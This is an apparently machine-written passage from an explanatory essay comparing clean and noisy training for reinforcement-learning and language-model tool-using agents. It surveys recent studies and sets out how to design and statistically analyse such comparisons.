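Outside the work of Bono and colleagues, clean-trained agents won clearly only on the two balancing tasks, where the other agents had trained with noisy sensors. That noise seems to have prevented learning altogether only on the double pole. Clean-trained agents lost clearly to matched agents under action noise on Walker2d and under mild noise in the emulated Atari games. For neural networks, almost all the evidence about the size of the effect under noise that moves an agent to a random state, as in Pac-Man, therefore comes from one appendix.

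## Should language-model agents train with clean or faulty tools?

A language-model agent reads text or screenshots, writes its next action and reads the result. It may operate a computer with mouse and keyboard, or call tools (functions in other software), for example to look up a customer's order. Developers usually train such agents in clean environments, where tools always work and simulated users know what they want. Researchers have recently questioned this practice in studies that add noise.

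The noise takes several forms. A pop-up window can cover the button the agent was about to click, which changes the state of the computer. A failed call returns an error message and leaves the state unchanged, as when the robot's wheels don't turn. A misleading output is observation noise, because the tool does its job but reports a wrong price or an outdated delivery status. A vague or contradictory request leaves part of the task unknown to the agent.

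Unlike the random jumps in Pac-Man, these disturbances usually have a right response. The agent can close the window, repeat the call, switch to another tool or ask the user. An agent trained with perfect tools never practises these responses, so it could do much worse when tools fail. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave each tool call a 40% chance of going wrong, with at most five random faults per task. Success rates fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. Still, a language model's pretraining covers error messages, so it is better prepared for a new fault than a table-based agent with no entry for that situation.

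### Interruptions on a desktop

*ENVS* compares clean and noisy training on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs running in a virtual machine. The agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, sees screenshots and has 15 steps per attempt. A program then checks whether the attempt succeeded, giving no partial credit. A task counts as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds. The 300 test tasks include 86 that the agents also trained on, which the original model could already solve occasionally.

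To create noise, the researchers wrote 153 small programs that imitate a second user or a busy computer. Of these, 45 open other applications and use them, for instance to take notes. Another 99 produce notifications, dialogs and similar interruptions, and 9 disturb the window the agent is using, for instance by pushing it aside. None of them makes a task impossible. The researchers set aside 24 for the test, so the noise-trained agents faced unfamiliar interruptions in it.

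They used two training methods. ARPO is online reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from its own latest attempts. The agent tries the same task eight times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. ARPO also stores successful attempts and replays them.

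The second method, which the paper introduces, separates the search for good attempts from the learning. At each step, a fixed copy of the model proposes 32 actions. A program groups similar actions and follows up to three of the most common groups, each in its own virtual machine. The method discards every branch that ends in failure and trains the model to imitate the rest, with extra weight on tasks that the search rarely solved. In the noisy version, only some of the branches had interruptions.

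| Training | Solved in the clean test | Solved in the noisy test |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.7% | 20.3% |
| ARPO, clean | 26.7% | 23.7% |
| ARPO, noisy | 22.3% | 21.7% |
| Search, clean | 30.3% | 28.3% |
| Search, noisy | 29.0% | 29.0% |

With ARPO, the clean-trained agent beat the noise-trained agent on the noisy test by 71 tasks to 65. With the search method, the noise-trained agent won by 87 to 85. If the tasks are independent and we treat the two agents' results as separate samples, the standard errors of these gaps are about 10 and 11 tasks, so neither gap is good evidence that one agent is better.

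All agents faced the same tasks with the same interruptions, so a task-by-task comparison would be more sensitive. Even then, a lead of six tasks reaches the usual 5% significance threshold only if the noise-trained agent solved no task that the clean-trained one missed, and a lead of two can't reach it. These calculations also leave out chance differences between training runs, which could be larger, because the researchers did not repeat training for every method.

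ARPO's result in the clean test is more informative. The noise-trained agent solved 67 tasks, compared with 80 for the clean-trained agent and 68 for the original model. Training with noise seems to have taught the agent almost nothing useful, or at least nothing that outweighed what it lost, as one would expect if noise had increased the learning error.

However, the noise-trained agents were not fully matched to the test. Each test task has one interruption, while in training the number rose with the agent's recent success rate on the task: none below 10%, one between 10% and 25%, up to three between 25% and 50%, and three to five above that. If each interruption takes one action to clear, five use up a third of the agent's steps.

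On a separate benchmark that tests whether the agent refuses when it should, the search method lowered the score from 14.8% to 1.9% with clean data but raised it to 16.7% with noisy data. The version with noisy data did at least as well as the clean one on all twelve additional benchmarks.

### Vague customers and unreliable tools

*Learning to Act under Noise* presents NoisyAgent, a method for training customer-service agents that call tools. The researchers used it to train the language models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and tested them in six areas: retail, airlines, telecoms, food delivery, in-store services and travel booking.

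Before a task starts, another language model may make the simulated customer leave out details, change their mind or add irrelevant information. During the task, the same model may replace a tool's result with an error, cut it short, pad it or insert false information. The task's goal stays the same and remains achievable.

Training begins without noise. Later, the agent makes some of its attempts at each task in a clean environment and some in a noisy one, and the program calculates the difference in success rates:

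$$\Delta = \text{success rate in clean attempts} - \text{success rate in noisy attempts}$$

When $\Delta$ falls below 0.05 for one type of noise, the program makes that noise more severe and more common. For example, it increases the noise for an agent that succeeds in 40% of clean attempts and 37% of noisy ones, but not for one that succeeds in 40% and 30%. Noisy attempts never exceed half of the total.

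The algorithm compares each attempt only with others of the same kind, clean or noisy. If it compared them all together, the clean attempts would seem more skillful on average just because they were easier.

The three baseline agents trained only in clean environments, using GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, reinforcement-learning algorithms that also compare attempts within a group. NoisyAgent builds on GSPO, so the comparison with GSPO best isolates the effect of training with noise. The noisy test used *AgentNoiseBench*, in which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) add user noise and tool noise to existing benchmarks while keeping the tasks solvable.

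Averaged over the six areas, noisy training raised the smaller model's score in the noisy test from 22.1% to 25.9% and the larger model's from 27.5% to 32.1%. In the clean test, it raised their scores by 1.3 and 1.8 points, respectively. The noise-trained agent beat GSPO in every area, with both models and in both tests.

That makes 24 wins out of 24, but they are far from independent. The four repetitions behind each score appear to repeat the test and not the training, which would leave one pair of training runs for each model. The two papers also share several authors and similar categories of noise, so the noise in training probably resembles the test more closely than in *ENVS*. (The appendix lists tasks from the clean versions of the test benchmarks as training data, while the main text describes synthetic tasks. The baselines presumably had the same ones.)

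In noisy retail tasks, NoisyAgent made an average of 11.4 tool calls, compared with 13.7 for GSPO, and wrote about twice as much to the customer. In one example, a customer wants to return a keyboard and a mouse. The original model finds both orders but then recommends desk lamps and never makes the return, while NoisyAgent completes it. In 78% of the 23 retail tasks that NoisyAgent solved and the original model failed, the original model similarly collected the information but didn't act on it. But the original model didn't get the reinforcement learning that NoisyAgent did, so we can't tell from these cases whether training with noise made the difference.

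### What happens when every attempt is noisy

The researchers also removed parts of NoisyAgent one at a time, using the smaller model and the food-delivery tasks.

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.50% | 22.25% |
| Noise without a schedule | 20.00% | 21.50% |
| No noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| No training | 11.75% | 13.75% |

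Clean training beat training in which every attempt was noisy, even in the noisy test. This looks like an indoor-training effect, although the paper argues for noise. The scores imply 100 tasks with four attempts each, so in the noisy test clean training had 64 successes and noisy training had 53, a gap only slightly larger than its standard error. In the clean test the counts were 85 and 59. That gap is harder to attribute to chance and suggests that constant noise mainly prevented learning.

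The schedule mattered much less than the clean attempts. Without the schedule, the agent had 80 successes in the noisy test instead of 86. But the two parts are hard to separate completely, because the schedule measures the gap between clean and noisy attempts and can't work as described without clean ones.

This helps reconcile the two studies. In the noisy ARPO training, all eight attempts at a task shared the same interruptions, so when the schedule added noise, the agent had no clean attempt to learn from. The search method mixed clean and noisy branches, as NoisyAgent does, and noisy training did no clear harm there. It also learned only from successes, so attempts ruined by an interruption used computing time but did not enter the training data.

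The learning signal offers a second explanation. ARPO's comparison within a group gives no information if all attempts succeed or all fail. If each of eight attempts succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of a mixed result is

$$1 - (1-p)^8 - p^8$$

On a hard task where noise lowers $p$ from 10% to 5%, this chance falls from 57% to 34%. On an easy task where noise lowers $p$ from 95% to 80%, it rises from 34% to 83%. Noise can therefore weaken the signal on hard tasks and strengthen it on easy ones. This may be why NoisyAgent improved slightly even in the clean test, and it is consistent with what *Learning to Act under Noise* suggests, that noise works as added difficulty.

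It doesn't fully explain ARPO's failure, because that schedule already spared the hardest tasks. The heavy interruptions on easier tasks, the lack of clean attempts or one unlucky training run could each be responsible.

A third study shows that noise in every training example isn't always harmful. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took a public 3-billion-parameter model that had learned tool use from 4,000 clean examples. They then trained a second agent from the same starting point with the same algorithm, but altered every example, for instance by adding typing errors, decoy tools or misleading tool descriptions. On noisy tests, the second agent scored 46.3% and the clean-trained agent 40.4%, a difference that chance would rarely produce on these tasks. The two were about equally accurate on clean tests. Training on a half-clean mixture worked about as well as training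 on only noisy examples.

The tasks in *AgentRobustBench* need only a single correct tool call, and the alterations leave the right answer unchanged. The reward also scores the tool's name and its parameters, not just overall success. An agent in this setting probably still gets useful feedback from noisy examples, while a desktop agent has to survive every interruption before it gets any reward. (The comparison may slightly favour the noise-trained agent, since Zhou and colleagues chose the version to test by its results on altered examples.)

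### How much noise costs a clean-trained agent

The benefit of noisy training also depends on how far noise lowers the score of an agent trained without it. The largest example is in Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), which compares training a 560-billion-parameter model without noise and with gradually increasing noise. This evidence isn't independent of NoisyAgent, because Meituan researchers worked on both and the methods are very similar. The table combines the report's results with those above. The NoisyAgent rows are averages over the six areas.

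| Agents | Clean-trained, clean test | Clean-trained, noisy test | Noise-trained, noisy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, ARPO | 26.7% | 23.7% | 21.7% |
| Desktop, search | 30.3% | 28.3% | 29.0% |
| NoisyAgent, smaller model | 28.6% | 22.1% | 25.9% |
| NoisyAgent, larger model | 35.9% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| LongCat, VitaBench | 28.6% | 13.3% | 20.5% |
| LongCat, τ²-Bench | 87.1% | 62.2% | 67.1% |
| *AgentRobustBench* | 63.8% | 40.4% | 46.3% |

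A single interruption on the desktop lowers the clean-trained agents' scores by only 2 or 3 points, so even perfect handling of interruptions could gain little more than that, unless the training also improved the agents' other skills. In the other five rows, noise lowers scores by 6 to 25 points, and noisy training recovers from a fifth to about three fifths of the loss. No method could recover all of it if even the best policy can't avoid some of the damage.

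Clean training also improves performance under noise. On the noisy version of VitaBench, the LongCat model scored 6.3% before reinforcement learning, 13.3% after clean training and 20.5% after noisy training, so clean training produced about half the gain of noisy training.

The similarity between training noise and test noise also matters. Zhou and colleagues tested agents on misleading tool descriptions. The agent trained with clean tools scored 18.8%, and training with other kinds of noise raised the score to 23.0%. Training on a set that included misleading descriptions, but was no larger, raised it to 30.3%.

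Some skills carry over to new kinds of noise. None of these agents had trained with tools that fail while running. In 1,194 tests where the first call returned an error, the agent trained only on altered examples gave up without retrying about 240 times, compared with 380 for the clean-trained agent. But it also made more wrong calls, about 462 compared with 428, so retrying didn't always lead to the right answer.

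### Learning to recover from a failed call

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) varied how often tool calls failed while training an agent to plan trips by searching for flights, hotels and restaurants. Each call failed with a fixed probability between 0 and 10% during training, and none failed in the final test. Failure rates up to 5% did little harm, but at 10% the agent learned more slowly and solved clearly fewer tasks. If a plan needs ten calls, at least one fails in 40% of attempts at a 5% rate and in 65% of attempts at a 10% rate. The paper attributes the damage to a shortage of successful attempts to learn from. Because the test had no failures, the experiment shows how failures affect learning but not which agent would do best with unreliable tools.

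*CLEANER* (2026) removes the agent's errors from the record it learns from. When the agent writes code that fails during training, it sees the error message and writes a corrected version. *CLEANER* then replaces the failed step with the corrected one, so the agent learns from a record in which it got the step right the first time. This makes sense for the agent's own mistakes, but it seems a poor preparation for a correct call that fails because a server is down, where the agent needs to learn to try again.

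Chen and colleagues instead make recovery more frequent in training. They observe that a model without help usually recovers too rarely to learn from it, so they give their agent written instructions about when to retry, which other tool can do the same job, and how often each kind of error has been recoverable. Half of the agent's attempts are free of faults. In the other half, the faults get harder over five stages. At first the agent only has to retry, later it may have to switch tools, and in the end the faults make some tasks impossible to solve.

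After this training, the agent solved 26.4% of new tasks with faulty tools when it no longer had the instructions, up from 20.1% for the original model. Its score with working tools hardly changed. But the instructions alone raised the original model's score with faulty tools to 36.9%, and training and instructions together reached 40.8%. The instructions had an advantage in this test because the program updated their recovery statistics after each completed task. With fixed statistics and a larger set of tasks, they still raised the original model's score from 23.2% to 37.8%. For a developer who knows which tools are likely to fail, telling the agent what to do when they fail may therefore matter more than whether it trains with clean or faulty tools.

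## How should one test whether clean training is better?

The answer has varied with the task, the kind of noise and the learning method, so anyone with a new task has to run the comparison on that task. This requires a simulator that can run with and without the noise, and a cross-evaluation table, which scores every training condition in every test condition. The table needs at least three training conditions: clean training, matched training, and clean training followed by noisy training, which is the schedule the tennis story suggests. Every training condition gets the same total number of moves.

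Testing several noise levels is useful because the best arm may change with the amount of noise. With levels of 0, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, there are seven training conditions: one clean arm, plus a version of each of the other two arms for every nonzero level. Testing usually takes much less compute than training, so every agent can play at all four levels. Testing agents at levels they weren't trained on shows what happens when a designer guesses the noise level wrongly. In the walking-robot experiments of Zhao and colleagues, agents trained with action noise of 0.2 scored 1,952 when the test noise was 0.4, while clean-trained agents scored 920. Noisy training therefore helped even at the wrong level, but without agents trained at 0.4 we can't tell how much a correct guess would have added.

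### A table with invented scores

These scores are invented to show how to read such a table.

| Training | Clean test | Noisy test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Noisy (matched) | 380 | 280 | 100 |
| Clean, then noisy | 395 | 310 | 85 |

The clean-trained agent is the better choice because it scores 20 points more than the matched agent in the noisy game. Comparing only the drops in score would make the two seem equally robust, since both lose 100 points in the noisy game.

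The matched agent is also 20 points behind in the clean test. This hints that it learned to play less well, but doesn't prove it, because an agent that learned the noisy game perfectly might also do worse in the clean one, like the walker who takes the long path away from the cliff.

In this example, the best choice is to train in the clean game first and add the noise later. If the third arm had scored only 280, the noisy phase might have erased the benefit of the clean phase. With a constant learning rate, a long noisy phase can overwrite most of what the agent learned in the clean phase. The noisy phase may therefore need a smaller learning rate.

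### Tuning each arm separately

A learning rate that suits the clean game may be too high for the noisy one, so each arm needs its own learning rate, exploration rule and training length. Changing one setting can reverse a ranking. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must respect safety limits, three methods scored between 25 and 34 on one task. Lowering one setting of the underlying PPO algorithm from 0.3 to 0.1 raised their scores to about 81, ahead of a fourth method that had been beating them.

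*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends trying the same number of settings for every method. If the clean and matched arms each use four learning-rate schedules with each of three exploration rules, the third arm also gets 12 combinations, even though it has an extra setting, the time of the switch to the noisy game. If the best setting is at the edge of the range tested, the range was probably too narrow.

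The setting with the highest measured score will look better than it is. If 12 settings are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 16 points too high on average. Patterson and colleagues therefore describe a two-stage procedure: the experimenter picks a setting for each arm, then trains new agents for the comparison with fresh random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random number generator). This removes the exaggeration, although the chosen setting may still not be the best.

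The experimenter also has to decide which score to tune for. If the noisy simulator is available during development, they should tune every arm for its score in noisy games kept separate from the final test. If they can't simulate the noise, they have to tune the clean-trained agent in the clean game. Clean training could win in one of these situations and lose in the other.

Scores from the training games are a poor substitute for a separate test. The agents that Zhao and colleagues trained with noisy sensors averaged 1,424 points in training but 3,036 in tests with the same amount of noise. Exploration during training may explain part of such a gap, and it can lower scores more in one training condition than in another.

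### How long to train

One should measure the budget in moves rather than games, as Patterson and colleagues also advise. If the noisy simulator runs more slowly, a second comparison at equal computing time will show whether the difference in speed changes the result.

The ranking can also depend on the training budget. Patterson and colleagues point out that shortening the usual Atari experiments dramatically changes the ranking of algorithms. A reasonable procedure is to keep doubling the training length until the difference between the arms has stayed about the same over two doublings. The learning rate needs retuning along the way, since lower rates tend to suit longer training.

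The experiment should plot the difference in test score between the clean-trained and matched agents against training length, because a single score at the end would not show whether the lead changed during training. Suppose the clean-trained agent leads until 200,000 moves and trails after that. A designer who can train for only 50,000 moves should then train without noise, and one who can train for a million should train with it.

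Experimenters should also decide in advance which version of each agent to test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that some published gains came mostly from reporting an agent's highest score during training instead of its final one. Noise makes scores fluctuate more, so picking the highest would probably favor the matched agent, which trains with noise.

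### One noisy world or many

The experimenter should decide before training whether the noise represents a fixed fault, like a robot's worn motor, or changing conditions, like the wind on a tennis court. If the agent will face one fixed set of noisy transition probabilities, the matched agent should train on exactly that set and may learn its peculiarities. If the noise changes from game to game, the matched agent should train on many draws and the test should use new ones, because an agent that trains on one draw and is tested on others isn't really matched.

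With fixed noise, the experiment needs several noisy worlds as well as several agents, because one world may happen to suit clean training. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) used a similar design to find out why training results varied, with eight training seeds for each of three independently collected batches of training data. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, and most of the rest came from the choice of batch and from unexplained differences between runs. If noisy worlds behave like those batches, 24 agents spread over several worlds will be more informative than 24 agents in one.

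### Exact answers for small games

In a small game, a computer can find out why one arm won. The program of Bono and colleagues already lists every state and calculates the transition function, which together with the rewards is all that value iteration needs. Value iteration starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly applies

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V_k(s')\big]$$

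Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an initial error of 500 points falls below 0.01 after 103 rounds. The best policy then takes the action with the highest value in each state. A noisy game with 3,200 states and four actions has about 41 million transition probabilities, which take roughly 330 megabytes.

The experimenter runs this once for the clean game and once for the noisy one. The same calculation without the maximum gives the exact expected score of any fixed policy, including those the agents learned, so no test games are necessary. Continuing the invented example, the results might be:

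| Policy | Clean game | Noisy game |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the clean game | 420 | 320 |
| Best for the noisy game | 410 | 330 |
| Learned by the clean-trained agent | 400 | 300 |
| Learned by the matched agent | 380 | 280 |

The clean-trained agent loses 330 − 320 = 10 points to the mismatch and another 20 to imperfect learning, while the matched agent loses 50 to imperfect learning. The matched agent's score in the clean game is also a sign of poor learning, because a perfect player of the noisy game would score 410 there, 30 points more than the matched agent. If the perfect player had scored only 380, the matched agent's clean score would not have been a sign of poor learning.

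If the clean game has several equally good policies, the loss from the mismatch may differ between them. To find the range, the experimenter can run value iteration twice in the noisy game, allowing only the actions that are best in the clean game. The first run uses the highest value in each state, and the second uses the lowest.

An exact calculation is simplest when the game draws new noise on every move, because the average transition function then describes the game exactly. If the game draws noise once per game, the average is only an approximation, because an agent that repeats an action in the same state gets the same noise again.

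The calculation must also weight later rewards as the test does. Patterson and colleagues recommend scoring agents by undiscounted totals when the discount factor is only part of the learning method. Value iteration can then run with $\gamma = 1$, as long as every policy eventually ends the game. The difference in undiscounted score between the resulting policy and the best policy for $\gamma = 0.9$ is the number of points the agent loses by optimizing the discounted total.

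Value iteration is impossible for most robots and language models. A matched agent with 20 times the normal training budget can partly replace it. This agent's score is a lower limit on the best achievable score in the noisy test, so if it scores 325 and the matched agent with the normal budget scores 280, the normal agent's learning error is at least 45 points.

### Counting agents, not games

Training 20 agents and testing each in 100 games gives 2,000 scores, but they aren't 2,000 independent pieces of evidence about a training method. An agent that learned badly plays badly in all of its games. If average skill varies between agents with standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and one agent's scores vary between games with standard deviation $\sigma_g$, the standard error for $n$ agents with $m$ games each is

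$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_a^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_g^2}{nm}}$$

Suppose $\sigma_a$ is 40 points and $\sigma_g$ is 350, as for a Pac-Man agent that wins half its games. The table shows the standard error of an arm's average score, along with the value you would get by wrongly treating all games as independent.

| Agents | Games per agent | Correct standard error | If all games were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
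| 20 | 100 | 11.9 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 100 | 8.4 | 5.6 |

Doubling the number of agents helps more here than playing ten times as many games. But too few test cases can also mislead. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) mentions a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain in *How Many Random Seeds?* how to choose the number of agents before the experiment. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ points at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about $15.7\,s^2/d^2$ agents, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the agents' measured scores. With 100 test games per agent, $s$ is about 53 in this example, so detecting a difference of 20 points takes 111 agents per arm. Calculating the scores exactly would reduce the number to 63.

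Experimenters can easily train that many table-based agents, but they often train only three to five large neural networks. In *CRAX*, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first few runs happened to have similar scores. *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that its intervals were reliable only with at least 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment. *ENVS* used a single training run per arm for some of its desktop agents, so it is impossible to estimate how much those results would vary with retraining.

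One can compute the interval by bootstrapping. A program randomly draws agents from each arm, with replacement, until it has as many as the arm originally had, and then calculates the difference between the arms. It repeats both steps about 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) resamples in two steps, first training seeds and then test items for each seed, so that the interval reflects chance variation in both. But the paper uses only three seeds, which allow just ten different combinations, and it describes its intervals as approximate.

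Pairing runs by seed can make the comparison more precise. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives every method the same 50 training seeds and averages the 50 differences. Pairing works well when the seeds that produce good results for one method also do so for the other. Clean and noisy training may diverge after a few moves, so shared seeds might help little here. A small pilot would show whether they help. Patterson and colleagues suggest separate random number generators for the agent and the environment, which at least lets both arms start from the same position and face the same ghosts at first.

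### Reporting the size of the difference

Agarwal and colleagues prefer intervals to p-values because a p-value doesn't show how large a difference is. For example, one might report that clean training was better by 20 points, with a 95% interval from 5 to 35. They also suggest reporting the probability that a run of one method beats a run of the other. If clean training leads by 20 points and each method's scores are roughly bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 53, that probability is about 60%. A designer who trains only one agent with each method would then see the worse method score higher about 40% of the time.

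Testing three arms at three noise levels above zero gives nine pairwise comparisons. To avoid picking out the most striking result afterwards, the experimenter can name the main comparison in advance, for example clean against matched training at the expected noise level. For the others, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends a correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.6% for nine.

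### Rare failures

An average score can hide an agent's occasional terrible failures. Suppose one agent scores 300 in every game, while another scores 350 in 95% of games and −650 in the other 5%. Both average 300, but few people would want the second one to control a robot. Clean training could well produce an agent like the second, since an agent trained without noise may play well until noise puts it in a position it never practised.

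Sometimes a whole training run fails. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN agents did very badly on a simple navigation task called Puddle World. A sample of ten agents would include none of them about 60% of the time. In another task, a few agents learned to jump off a cliff immediately in every game. The interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the scores, would remove these agents from the results. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for summarising many tasks with few runs, but they also recommend plotting the share of runs above each possible score, which shows the failures.

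For each arm, the experimenter could report the share of agents that failed and the average score in the worst 5% of games. The single lowest score is less useful because it tends to fall as the number of games rises. According to *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, even if all 50 training runs succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate extends down to 92.9%, so as many as one run in 14 might fail.

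### What robustness benchmarks can't tell without a matched agent

Many robustness benchmarks train agents in a standard environment and report how much their scores drop when the environment changes. A policy with a small drop can still perform poorly. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from simulated driving in bad weather. The method DrQ, which had driven poorly even in training, lost about 40% of its training score. SRM lost about 51% but still scored 45 points, compared with 23 for DrQ.

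A high score under noise doesn't show that an agent trained with noise, either. In the invented table, the agent that trained without noise beats the one that always trained with it. Anyone who wants to credit noisy training for a good benchmark result has to train the same method without noise and compare the two.

A large loss is also hard to interpret. Wibowo and colleagues report that a simulated running robot scored 5,751 points in a normal test and 3,790 with noise in its actions. All the agents in that comparison trained without action noise. Part of the 1,961-point loss may be unavoidable, because even a perfect policy can't make the robot run as fast when noise disturbs its actions. In the invented game, noise lowers the best possible score from 420 to 330, so even a perfect player loses 90 points.

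*WILDS* (2020), a collection of image, text and other datasets for supervised learning, explains that isolating the effect of a changed environment requires keeping the test the same and varying only the training. In one of its tasks, a program had to find heads of wheat in photographs from regions that were not in its training data. It reached 49.6% accuracy, while a program trained on a mixture including those regions reached 63.3% on the same test. So at least part of the difficulty came from the training data rather than from harder photographs.

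In reinforcement learning, even this comparison can underestimate the harm from the change if the matched agent learned badly. By that measure, the change in the invented game would appear to raise the score by 20 points, as if unfamiliar noise were an advantage. The mismatch actually lowers the score by 10 points, but the matched agent's poor learning hides the loss. Benchmark designers should therefore tune the matched agent as carefully as the others and train it for longer if its score is still rising.

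The results also apply only to the kind of noise tested. For the same running robot, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced the score to 3,790 when it affected the actions and to 901 when it affected the observations. A designer who expects both kinds would need a matched training arm for each, and probably one for the combination.
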